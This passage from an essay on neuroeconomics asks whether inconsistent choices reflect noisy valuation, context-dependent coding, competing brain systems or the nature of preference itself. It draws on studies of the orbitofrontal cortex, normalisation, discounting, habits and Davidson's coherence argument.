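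The role of the orbitofrontal cortex is also disputed. Barack contrasts the theory that it represents value with a newer theory that it represents the animal's situation, including rules the animal has to infer. Monkeys with damage there can still learn which objects bring rewards, which is surprising if the region stores values. But they keep choosing the object paired with a food they have just eaten their fill of, so they seem unable to update the food's value. Monkeys with extensive damage have tracked hidden rules as well as healthy monkeys do, which counts against the newer theory. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found that switching off part of the region did not affect rats' choices.

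Individual neurons also differ greatly, and many in the region show no relation to value. *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* argues that the neurons can still encode value reliably as a group. On balance, the evidence favours some common scale for familiar goods in repeated choices, which are what most of these experiments test. The evidence is much weaker for unfamiliar choices between things as different as a career and a friendship.

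### What damage to the frontal lobe does

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex violated transitivity more often than healthy people when choosing between foods. They concluded that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values. But if a person's choices are noisy enough, they can violate transitivity even when the person's preferences are transitive.

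Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but picks the preferred option only 90% of the time. If she makes each choice once, her choices will form a cycle with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If she picks the preferred option 70% of the time, the probability rises to 21%. Her preferences are transitive in both cases, so counting cycles can't show whether brain damage makes preferences cyclic or only makes choices less reliable.

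To separate these possibilities, Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which they define to include the orbitofrontal cortex, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 with no damage. Everyone chose between two artworks, two brands of chocolate or two gambles at a time. In each category, they saw every pair from a set of five items 15 times and every pair from a larger set once.

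The researchers applied the mixture model, in which rankings change but are always transitive, to the repeated choices. This is a demanding standard for five items, since only about 5% of all possible combinations of choice percentages meet it. They used the single choices to measure the rate of cyclical choices, counting one whenever someone picked an item over another that that person had chosen more often overall.

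| Group | People | Cyclical choices | Significant violations of the mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 13 | 9.9% | 0 of 39 tests |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.1% | 1 of 30 tests |
| No damage | 20 | 5.7% | 5 of 60 tests |

The patients with ventromedial damage made more cyclical choices than healthy people, as in earlier studies, but none significantly violated the mixture model. The few violations came from the other groups, and all but one involved gambles.

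Response times supported the same interpretation. Yu and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for one option accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The fluctuations were larger in the patients with ventromedial damage than in either other group, and nothing else in the model differed significantly. These patients also took less time than healthy people when they chose against their own average ranking (4.8 seconds versus 6.4), as expected if a random fluctuation had carried the evidence over the threshold.

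Damage to the ventromedial region seems to make preferences less stable without making them cyclic. Other parts of the brain may compute values too, in which case losing one part would make the result less precise. Or the region may help people remember what they chose before and choose it again, without computing values itself.

The study is small, and the increase in cyclical choices was only just significant. People with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe showed a similar increase, which earlier studies had not found. The test is also easier to pass when choices are noisy. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses against these preferences a third of the time, will pick A over B 67% of the time, B over C 67% and A over C 33%. Since 0.67 + 0.67 − 0.33 is about 1, this person would just pass. Some of the patients with the most cyclical choices were about this noisy on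 many pairs, so the test could have missed a weak cycle in them, though it would probably have caught a strong one.

Healthy brains are noisy as well. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, 2019) scanned 33 people while each made 108 choices. In each choice, the person divided tokens between two accounts, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. Nobody's choices fitted a utility function perfectly. The median person had 59 violations of consistency, compared with a median of more than 4,500 for simulated people who chose at random.

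The researchers measured how much each choice added to a person's inconsistency by calculating the total with and without that choice. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and two other regions rose with this measure and with the value of the chosen lottery. A visual area checked for comparison showed no such link. Their explanation is that the brain's estimate of value fluctuates, and an unusually large fluctuation produces both more activity and a worse mistake. A hard choice might also produce both, and one of the regions is known to respond to difficulty. The analysis accounted for how long people spent on each choice, which partly addresses this objection.

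If random fluctuation were the only cause of inconsistency, averaging a person's answers would recover a ranking without misrepresenting what she values. But an average can erase differences that matter to her. For example, an adviser might pick the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching, and her choices would look random to anyone who didn't know her timetable.

### Values that depend on the alternatives

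The brain's response to an option may also depend on the alternatives in a systematic way. Many sensory neurons respond to how strong a stimulus is compared with its surroundings. The usual model is divisive normalisation, in which the brain divides the response to one thing by the combined strength of everything present. Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, fitted this formula to neurons in two monkeys that chose between a certain amount of water and a gamble:

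R = R_max × (β + V₁) / (σ + V₁ + V₂)

Here R is the neuron's firing rate, V₁ and V₂ are the average amounts of water the options give, R_max sets the highest firing rate, and β and σ adjust the baseline and the sensitivity. About 28% of the neurons responded to the relative value of the options while the monkey was looking at them. The formula fitted these neurons better than several alternatives and accounted for 40% of the variation in their average responses. It did poorly when only one option could give water, so the normalisation may depend on having a real choice.

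With three options, the formula's divisor also includes the value of the third. Suppose A is worth 50 and B is worth 40, with R_max at 100, β at 0 and σ at 10. Suppose also that the difference between the two responses fluctuates randomly with a standard deviation of 10.

| Third option | Response to A | Response to B | Gap | Chance that A's response is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 10 | 84% |
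| Worth 10 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 9.1 | 82% |
| Worth 25 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 79% |

A better third option narrows the gap between A and B, so noise hides the difference more often. But the formula divides both by the same number, so their order never changes, and without noise the chooser would always respond more to A. This kind of normalisation makes people less reliable at picking what they prefer without changing their preferences.

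The neuroscientist Kenway Louie and colleagues reported in 2013 that monkeys and people behave in this way, choosing less accurately between two good options as the value of a third increased. In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues failed to replicate the effect in people. An alternative explanation is that valuable things attract attention. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018) reported that people tended to look first at higher-value options, and that where they looked first helped predict their choices. A valuable third option could therefore distract them from the other two without changing how the brain values anything.

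Other experiments found the opposite: choices were better when the third option was more valuable. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) found both effects in data from three sites. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) says there is still little consensus on whether such an option makes decisions better or worse.

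Jurewicz, Sleezer and colleagues (2024), in *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value*, offer a different account of why a poor third option might make choices worse. They recorded 122 neurons in two monkeys that searched through several offers of juice. If the firing rates of all the neurons together are treated as a point in space, the point moved along a curve as offers got better, rather than along the straight line that a simple encoding of value would produce. Jurewicz and colleagues derived from the curve that monkeys should choose worse when an irrelevant offer is worse, which is what they observed. The monkeys still took the best offer they had seen about 95% of the time.

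### When learning reverses a preference

A different kind of adjustment can reverse preferences even without noise. In range adaptation, the brain stretches its scale to fit the values available in a particular setting. In the simplest version, the worst option scores 0, the best scores 1, and anything else scores

(value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose a gambler learns about two slot machines in one casino that pay $10 and $6 on average, and two in another that pay $2 and $1. On the adapted scale, the $10 and $2 machines both score 1, while the $6 and $1 machines both score 0. With these scores, she can pick the better machine in each casino. But if she remembers only the scores and later has to choose between the $6 and $2 machines, she will pick the $2 machine.

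Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues with a similar result. People learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one. Presumably nobody would rather lose money than win it, so these people could correct their choice without changing any of their values.

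Hayden and Niv take the result as evidence for learning without values. In their explanation, people learned to choose the option that brought fewer punishments because it was the right choice in its own setting. Range adaptation, in which people learn values on a local scale, predicts the same choice. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) compared ways the scale might adjust and found that divisive normalisation did not describe people's learning well. Both explanations imply that people lost information as they learned, so telling someone the outcomes of each option would probably help more than asking which one they really want.

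Neurons can adapt without making choices inconsistent. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes neurons in monkeys whose firing rates rose more steeply with value when the available values covered a smaller range. If later stages of the decision had not corrected for this change, the monkeys' preferences between juices would have shifted whenever the range of one juice's values changed. The preferences did not shift, so the brain must have corrected for the adaptation before the monkey chose.

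### Why limited brains might choose inconsistently

Neurons fire within a limited range and with some noise, which gives the brain a good reason to adapt its scale of value to the available options. Suppose a neuron fires up to 100 times a second and the rest of the brain can only detect differences of 5, so the neuron can distinguish about 20 levels. If one fixed scale covered everything up to a $40,000 car, each level would span $2,000, and the neuron would respond the same way to every ice cream in a shop. If the scale ran only from $0 to $10 while the person was buying ice cream, the neuron could distinguish differences of 50 cents. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (2012) proposes that the effects of context on choice follow from the physical limits of neurons.

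The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, provides an unusually clear example of such a limit. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) placed a few hundred worms at a time on a plate with two attractive odours, A and B, and tested whether adding a third, C, changed the proportion that went to each. In most combinations, C didn't change the worms' relative preference between A and B. But when a neuron that detected A, the more attractive odour, also detected C and didn't detect B, the worms' preference shifted away from A, and they sometimes preferred B.

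Normalisation can explain the reversal if C adds to the divisor for A but not for B. In the earlier example, a third option worth 30 would reduce the response to A from 50 to 38.5 and leave the response to B at 40. Mutant worms with an extra copy of the shared neuron reversed their preference at lower concentrations of C. Cohen and colleagues also considered whether A and C together might smell like something harmful, which would have made the reversal sensible, as the offer of cocaine does for Sen's guest. But the worms liked the mixture more than A alone. The reversal seems to happen because worms smell A less well when C is nearby.

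A method that produces cyclic preferences can make choices more accurate. The psychologist Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues argued in 2016 that people who compare two streams of information give less weight to whichever item is lower at each moment. Suppose someone compares one option with scores of 50, 60 and 70 to another with scores of 40, 50 and 60, and halves the lower score in each pair. The first option's total stays at 180, while the second's falls from 150 to 75. If noise with a standard deviation of 50 then affects the comparison of the totals, the chance of choosing the better option rises from 73% to 98%.

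The same method produces a cycle of preferences among the three gambles with equal prizes. When P pays $100, $200 and $300 and Q pays $300, $100 and $200, halving the lower prize in each situation gives P a total of 550 and Q a total of 450. Q beats R by the same margin, and R beats P. The method can also favour the worse option, as when a score of 50 in all three situations beats scores of 80, 40 and 40. Someone with a noisy brain may still do better using this method, despite its mistakes. If she could add up the scores without noise, she would have no reason to halve any.

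The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston have shown with mathematical models that natural selection can favour animals whose choices are intransitive. Their explanation doesn't depend on noise. The foods an animal can see may indicate what it will find next, and this can affect which one it should take. Consider a forager with three kinds of food:

| Food | Mouthfuls | Minutes to eat |
|---|---|---|
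| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Suppose A and B appear together only when food is plentiful and the forager can find two mouthfuls a minute elsewhere. It should take A, because A and two more minutes of foraging yield 7 mouthfuls, while B yields 5 in the same time. Suppose the other pairs appear only when food is scarce and foraging yields half a mouthful a minute. The forager should then take B over C, for 5 mouthfuls in three minutes instead of 4.5, and C over A, for 4 in two minutes instead of 3.5. Its choices form a cycle, although it always collects as much food as it can.

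Like the gambler who bets on the likelier winner of each race, the forager has one aim. Its choices look inconsistent only if the descriptions of A and B leave out the time of plenty. Such models are a good reason not to assume that every cyclic choice is a mistake, but they are weak evidence that valuing itself is inconsistent, because each model assumes that the animal's choices serve a single quantity, such as food or offspring.

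The argument from limited precision does not establish that conclusion either. It attributes inconsistency to a shortage of neurons, time or energy, so a creature with more of these could presumably value the same things and choose more consistently. Even monkeys correct for range adaptation when they choose between juices. But the shortage is permanent for humans, and making one kind of choice more precise may make another less precise. For example, a person who used a single scale for ice creams and cars would be consistent about both but hardly able to choose between ice creams.

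Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that the problem is more basic than imprecision. In their view, people have no universal scale of value and can compare options only with respect to a particular value that the situation supplies. In their example, a university has to appoint one of two lecturers. One has the better research record, with a citation score of 62 against 40, and the other has the better teaching ratings, 7 out of 10 against 4. Walasek and Brown hold that no scale exists for weighing the 22-point difference in citations against the 3-point difference in teaching, so people can only rank the candidates in each respect and combine the rankings. They expect this to produce some inconsistency however well the brain works, because of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow that resembles Steedman and Krause's result about combining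 preferences.

Brain imaging gives some reason to doubt that different values lack a common scale, since the same regions respond to money, food and attractive faces. But a shared region could use a different scale on each occasion, and responses to snacks and trinkets are weak evidence about how people value research and teaching. An appointment committee could make its decisions consistent by adopting an exchange rate between research and teaching, but more precise brains would not help its members decide which rate to adopt.

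## Models with several systems of choice

Many theories attribute a person's inconsistent choices to two or more systems in the mind, each with its own method of choosing. If one of these systems holds the person's values and the others only interfere, disabling the others would remove the inconsistency and leave the values unchanged.

### Why a choice reverses as a reward draws near

Many of these theories try to explain why someone plans to wait for a larger reward and then takes a smaller one when it is close. The usual explanation starts from how value falls with delay. Kable and Glimcher, in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), found that this formula described people's choices well:

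Value now = amount / (1 + *k* × days of delay)

The number *k* measures impatience. It ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1189 among the participants, with a median of about 0.01. Suppose a woman with a *k* of 0.01 can have $20 on a certain date or $30 sixty days later.

| Days until the $20 is due | Value of the $20 | Value of the $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $12.50 | $13.64 |
| 20 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| 0 | $20.00 | $18.75 |

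She prefers the $30 until 20 days before the $20 is due, and then she switches to the $20. She switches because she discounts early delays more steeply than later ones. The first 60 days of waiting take 37.5% off a reward's value, and the next 60 take off only 27% of what remains. Economists call it exponential discounting when every day takes off the same percentage, and they usually regard it as rational. If she discounted that way, the extra 60 days would always reduce the value of the $30 by the same proportion, and she would never switch.

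Her preferences at any one moment fit a utility function, so she breaks none of the axioms. But she changes her mind without learning anything new, and a trader who knew her *k* could charge her for swapping to the $30 in advance and again for swapping back.

People don't always behave as the formula predicts. Glimcher, Kable and Louie, in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, gave ten people several hundred choices each, and the results fitted neither the standard theory nor models of inner conflict. Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, propose that people discount from the soonest available reward instead of from the present. The woman would then compare $20 with $18.75 however far off both rewards were, so she would want the $20 all along. But Sharma and Khan (2021), in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated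 with early activation of insula*, found that 24 people chose more impulsively when one reward was immediate than when both were delayed by the same additional time. The formula predicts this pattern, though the experiment compared answers to different questions and did not follow anyone as a reward drew near.

### Planners, doers and bargains

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, the economists Shefrin and Thaler (1977) divided a person into a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom exists for one period and cares only about that period. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about spending, or take the decision away by sending part of the person's salary straight to a pension fund. Shefrin (2025) calls the version published in 1981 the first formal economic model of choice with two systems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described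 the model as one of Thaler's main contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics.

In this model, inconsistency is a conflict between two sets of preferences, each of which may be consistent on its own. The planner consumes nothing and gets all its utility from what the doers enjoy, which is a reason not to treat its preferences alone as the person's real ones. The planner decides how much each period should get, but what is worth having depends on the doers' preferences.

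The psychiatrist George Ainslie's *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) describes a marketplace, with no planner, in which options compete by the reward they offer. Because value falls steeply at short delays, different motives win at different times, and the success of each depends on the motives that follow it. A motive that favours the $30 may therefore lead the woman to prevent herself from taking the $20 before it comes within reach.

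Bargaining among her motives can also lead her to wait. Suppose she will face the same choice again in 60 days and in 120. If she considers only today's choice, she prefers the $20. But if she considers all three choices together, the smaller payments are worth 20 + 12.50 + 9.09 = $41.59 to her now, and the larger ones are worth 18.75 + 13.64 + 10.71 = $43.10. She will therefore wait if she expects that giving in today means giving in every time. According to a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ainslie thinks the will is this kind of bargaining and not a separate organ.

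In Ainslie's account, no motive is foreign to a person, because no single motive represents her true self. A bargain between her motives makes her choices consistent by changing what she expects to do later, while the motives themselves stay the same. This seems to separate inconsistency from values, though Ainslie warns that it can go too far. A saver who treats every small purchase as a precedent may become unable to enjoy her money, and so lose something she values by becoming consistent.

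### Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed control

Neuroscientists often distinguish systems by how they select an action rather than by how far ahead they look. Pavlovian control produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food and shrinking from harm. Habitual control repeats actions that were rewarded before in the same situation. Goal-directed control selects actions by their expected outcomes and how good those outcomes would be. These systems can conflict, for instance when someone has to keep still to win a prize but the prospect of winning makes her reach for it. *Action versus valence in decision making* reports that people learn poorly in such conflicts, although the experiments it describes gave no evidence that Pavlovian and learned control occupy separate parts of the brain.

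In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan ask why a brain would have both habits and plans. They draw on experiments in which hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever when it no longer delivers pellets. Moderately trained rats press much less. Extensively trained rats press about as much as before, unless they have learned two actions that bring two different foods. Damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, prevents the habit from forming. Damage to part of the frontal lobe makes even moderately trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

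Daw and colleagues explain these results with two methods of estimating how good an action is. Tree search works through the consequences step by step, from lever to pellet to tray. It makes good use of limited experience and adjusts at once when the pellets go bad, but each step adds some error. Caching stores a single number for pressing the lever, learned from past rewards. The number is easy to look up, but it takes longer to learn and contains no record of what the reward was. Each system tracks how uncertain its estimate is, and the brain uses the more certain estimate.

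In simulations, tree search gave more certain estimates early in training. After long training with one action and one food, caching gave more certain estimates for the lever. With two actions and two foods, the simulated animal had less experience of each, and tree search's estimates remained more certain. This matches what the rats did.

When a rat presses a lever for food it would refuse to eat, the inconsistency is a side effect of saving effort, not a sign that part of the rat values pressing levers. Daw and colleagues contrast their account, in which both systems pursue the same ends, with economic theories in which impulse or emotion interferes with a rational controller. If they are right, there is no conflict of values to settle, and faster or more accurate calculation would remove the inconsistency.

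### Looking for two systems in the brain

In 2004 the neuroscientist Samuel McClure and colleagues seemed to have found something like the planner and the doer. They scanned the brains of 14 people choosing between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates from that day to six weeks later. Parts of the brain's reward system, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option was money that day. Regions at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe responded equally at every delay, and were more active than the reward regions when people chose to wait.

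McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one. They linked the two systems to a formula that multiplies the value of any delayed reward by a fixed fraction and then discounts it at a constant rate. If the fraction is 0.9 and there is no further discounting, $11 tomorrow is worth $9.90, so the person prefers $10 today. If both payments are put off by a year, the $10 is worth $9 and the $11 is still worth $9.90, so the person prefers to wait the extra day.

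Kable and Glimcher tested this idea by measuring each person's *k* and then scanning ten people as they chose between $20 now and up to $110 later. If the reward regions belonged to an impatient system, their response to delayed money should fall faster with delay than the value implied by the person's choices. The response fell at the same rate as that value in both patient and impatient people. A single value signal could also explain McClure's result, because a choice that includes money today usually contains a more valuable option. McClure and colleagues had tried to rule this out, but they assumed a constant discount of 7.5% a week, whereas Kable and Glimcher's measured values of *k* differed more than two-hundredfold.

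Later evidence mostly favours the single signal. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, report that experiments in their laboratory found no sign that the supposedly patient regions give extra weight to delayed rewards. Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, combined 80 imaging studies with 3,235 participants. Among the analyses of subjective value, 62.5% reported a peak of activity near the same point in the striatum. But comparisons of impatient with patient choices did not reveal the two expected networks. The largest cluster for patient choices was in a region that controls movement, and in most of the studies that contributed to it, people pressed a button with the middle finger for the later reward and the index finger for the earlier one.

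Twenty studies found no significant difference in favour of impatient choices, while only two found no significant result for subjective value. Kable is one of the authors, but the team registered its plan in advance, and leaving out studies of patients with psychiatric disorders and other conditions made little difference. The team also found, as McClure had, that the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when an immediate reward was on offer, but the evidence weighs against the interpretation that this activity belongs to a separate impatient system. Scanners are coarse, however, so they could miss two groups of neurons with different preferences in the same region.

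The evidence for a division between habits and plans is better. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted part of the right frontal lobe and found that people planned less and relied more on something like caching. This comes close to silencing one system, though most people would want to keep that system, which does the planning.

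### Objections to two-system theories

The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories rarely specify what would count as a separate system. Many of the contrasts the theories rely on, such as fast versus slow or emotional versus rational, are matters of degree. Because the systems are defined so loosely, the theories can accommodate almost any result.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in 2018 that mental processes don't divide into two types, one unintentional, unconscious, uncontrollable and efficient, and the other the reverse. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, only two of which fit this division. Skilled typing fits neither type, because the typist hits each key intentionally while hardly noticing what her fingers are doing.

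Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who defend the distinction between two kinds of thinking, had already given up the claim that the features of each kind always occur together. They define the slower kind by its need for working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once, and say that the other features only tend to accompany it. This seems a reasonable defence of the distinction, but it gives no reason to believe that one kind of thinking holds a person's values, since people use working memory to plan crimes as well as to plan for retirement.

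Psychologists still use the theory. The introduction to *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards* (2026), for example, presents it as a simple explanation of impatience. The theory may be useful as a description of how choices feel, but the brain research doesn't identify a system whose preferences are the person's own.

### Which system speaks for the person

Goal-directed control has the best claim to express an agent's values. Once the pellets make the rat ill, its habit no longer gets it anything it wants. Wang and Monterosso give a human equivalent, a woman who changes jobs and then absent-mindedly drives to her old workplace. She corrects herself without a struggle as soon as she notices. She would lose nothing she cares about if the habit were removed, so this inconsistency can be separated from having values.

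A smoker who is trying to quit, by contrast, doesn't turn back when she realises that she is on her way to buy cigarettes. Wang and Monterosso argue that most so-called bad habits are also temptations, which appeal because of what they will bring. They point out that more smokers abstain when they are paid a small amount each day to do so, as one would expect if they were weighing outcomes. The smoker may plan her route to the shop carefully. Goal-directed control works out how to get an outcome, whether that is a cigarette or good health, so it is not the same as Thaler's planner, and suppressing her habits would not remove the temptation.

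The goal-directed system also depends on other processes to learn what is worth pursuing. Tree search can predict that pressing a lever will bring a pellet, but a rat learns how good the pellet is by eating it. In some experiments, rats pressed the lever less only after they had tasted the food again in their new condition. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system needs this experience to learn that the food is no longer attractive. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the system more certain, which gives it control. If the usual explanation is right, a goal-directed system cut off from feeling would keep pursuing things the animal no longer wanted.

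Habits can also protect what a person cares about. Wang and Monterosso describe a woman who always runs after her morning coffee and may never consider that she isn't in the mood. They cite evidence that people with the fewest self-control problems have strong habits in matters such as health and money, rather than an unusual ability to override their impulses. Without her habit, the runner would have to decide each morning whether to run, and sometimes she would stay at home.

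Feeling sometimes does better than deliberation, too. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn concludes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but when the chance comes he can't do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, which his reasoning leaves out. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1993 that students who had to analyse their reasons before choosing a poster were less happy with it weeks later than students who simply chose. Putting their reasons into words may have led the first group to favour whatever was easy to explain.

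These cases make it hard to give deliberation general authority, but they don't give it to feeling either, since sympathy can also lead someone to cover up a friend's cruelty. We trust Huck's sympathy because we think Jim's freedom matters and suspect that Huck, underneath, thinks so too. We distrust the rat's habit because we know the rat no longer wants the pellets. In both cases we use our existing view of what the chooser values to decide which system to trust. Knowing which system produced a preference is evidence about whether the preference is a mistake, but it can't replace that view.

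Even a system with full authority might be inconsistent. The academic with the free Saturday had a reason for each of his three preferences, and none came from habit or a sudden craving. His preferences would still be circular if they came from deliberation alone.

### Systems as voters

If no system has the final say, perhaps the person's preferences are a fair compromise among them. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such compromises face a limit. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more voters, over three or more options, into one complete and transitive ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

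- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Majority rule meets the four conditions but doesn't always give a transitive ranking, and it can produce a cycle among three marriage partners. If the systems in a mind are voters, then either the mind breaks one of the conditions or its overall preferences will be cyclic or incomplete for some combinations of the systems' rankings. This holds even if every system is coherent, so the inconsistency need not come from an error in any system. The theorem does not imply that such combinations often arise.

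Some of the conditions are less compelling within one mind than in a parliament. Unlike a citizen, a habit has no life of its own and so no right to a say. If goal-directed control did represent the person, its preferences should always prevail. The systems may also disagree in fewer ways than the theorem allows. Suppose three systems are choosing the size of a dessert, and each has a favourite size and likes the others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then always gives a transitive ranking. This is not guaranteed if the desserts also differ in taste and healthiness.

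The condition that only the ranking of A and B matters also stops a rule from considering how strongly each voter prefers A to B. Daw and colleagues' rule does use amounts, as well as certainty. Suppose the two systems estimate the chance that each of two actions will bring food:

| | Tree search | Caching | More certain system | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.5 | Caching | 0.5 |
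| Action B | 0.7 | 0.3 | Tree search | 0.7 |

The rule gives every action one number, so the ranking is complete and transitive at any given moment. Neither system is a dictator. But the animal will favour B even though both systems rank A higher. The rule avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by giving up both unanimity and the restriction to rankings.

Letting the more certain system decide may be reasonable when both systems are estimating the same thing, because the more certain estimate will usually be closer to the truth. It makes less sense for a planner and a doer who want different things. A doer can be entirely certain that it wants to spend the money today, but that certainty doesn't justify letting it do so.

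Reaching a compromise between systems with different aims would require comparing the strength of their preferences. Economists have long doubted that anyone can make this comparison between separate people. It is more plausible within one brain, where a common value signal may put the motives on one scale. Such a signal could explain which motive a person acts on, but the person may still reject the weight it gives each motive. A smoker's craving may well be stronger than her concern for her health on the day she decides to quit, but she would not conclude that she cares more about smoking.

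## Whether valuing requires coherence or rules it out

Some philosophers think the nature of preferences and values limits how consistent or inconsistent a person can be. A feature is constitutive of a thing if the thing would not be what it is without that feature. On one view, coherence is constitutive of preference, so someone whose attitudes conflicted everywhere would have no preferences at all. This suggests that inconsistency is a local fault in a mostly coherent set of preferences. On another view, refusing to make certain comparisons is constitutive of some values, so nobody with complete preferences could have those values. Making someone's preferences complete, as the axioms require, could then destroy something they care about.

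### Why preferences need a coherent background

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, argues for the first view from the way we tell attitudes apart. Someone who believes that it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. If a man's supposed belief about rain had no such effect on what he did or what else he believed, we would have little reason to call it a belief about rain. The argument has five steps:

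1. An attitude is the attitude it is partly because of its connections with other attitudes, with actions and with the world.
2. Many of these connections are rational, as when a belief and a desire together give someone a reason to act.
3. An attitude therefore can't lose most of these connections and remain the same attitude.
4. Preferences are attitudes of this kind.
5. So nobody has preferences unless their attitudes as a whole are largely coherent.

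To learn what a stranger prefers, an observer must start by assuming that he is much like other people and wants warmth, love, security and freedom from pain. She can then discover exceptions one at a time. If she found nothing but exceptions, she would have better reason to think that she had misunderstood him than that all his preferences conflicted.

In *Psychology as Philosophy*, Davidson (1974) describes an experiment he ran with Merrill Carlsmith. People chose between every pair of options in a small set, then did the same in a series of later sessions. The options were complicated enough that people could not remember their earlier choices, and nobody learned what they had earned until the end. Cycles in their choices gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. When Davidson combined all the sessions and counted the option a person chose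 more often from each pair as the preferred one, he found almost no cycles. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

He concluded that observers find it easy to treat inconsistent choices as slips in carrying out a consistent preference. He thought they had little alternative, since he could not say what would convince anyone that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time. That was more plausible in 1974 than it is now, because the studies of response times and choice proportions that found true cycles in some people offer the kind of evidence he could not describe. A defender of his view can reply that those studies also rely on a coherent background, because they assume that participants understood the gambles and wanted the money.

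Davidson also imagines a dispute with a tenant who can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. The tenant prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because each time the extra cost is slight. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is a lot. When accused of breaking the rules of decision theory, he answers that those are someone else's rules. He adds that he will take the large house if all three are available, and that he prefers the small one to it only when the medium one is not on offer. Davidson concedes that he might have trouble explaining what is irrational about this. He decides that asking the tenant to accept the rules was a mistake, because everyone who has preferences already follows them most of the time. On this view, a person who breaks the rules departs from their own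 standards, not just a critic's.

This argument doesn't quite apply to the tenant. He presumably prefers a lower rent for the same house and a bigger house for the same rent, and he has thousands of other consistent preferences. Those are enough to make him intelligible, so the argument gives him no reason to think that his standards forbid this particular cycle. Davidson half admits this when he says that there is no definite list of basic principles and that it would be a mistake to worry about exactly where he has drawn the line.

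### How much inconsistency a person can have

Since there is no list, there is no threshold either. Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* explains that on this view coherence comes in degrees, and the less coherent a person's attitudes are, the less determinate it is what the person thinks. Suppose a man's preferences among ten holidays fit a ranking, except that he prefers the tenth to the first. The ranking fits 44 of his 45 preferences between pairs, and nobody would doubt that he has these preferences. Now suppose another man's preferences put nine holidays in a circle, and he prefers each one to the next four. Every holiday beats four others and loses to four, so we can't say which he likes best, or guess from the pattern what he wants from a holiday.

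On Davidson's view, it should be unclear whether the second man has preferences among holidays or only a fixed way of picking them. But his choices are perfectly predictable, and he might give a sensible reason for each. If he did, most people would say he preferred one holiday to another, however strange the overall pattern. This suggests that the second step of the argument is too strong. A preference needs some stable connection with reasons and actions, but that connection can hold for each pair of options without holding across all of them.

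Even if the argument is sound, it limits only the total amount of inconsistency. Someone could have cyclic preferences about careers, houses and marriage partners and still be easy to understand, because the decisions people find hardest involve only a small part of their preferences. That person would still want to eat when hungry and to come in from the cold.

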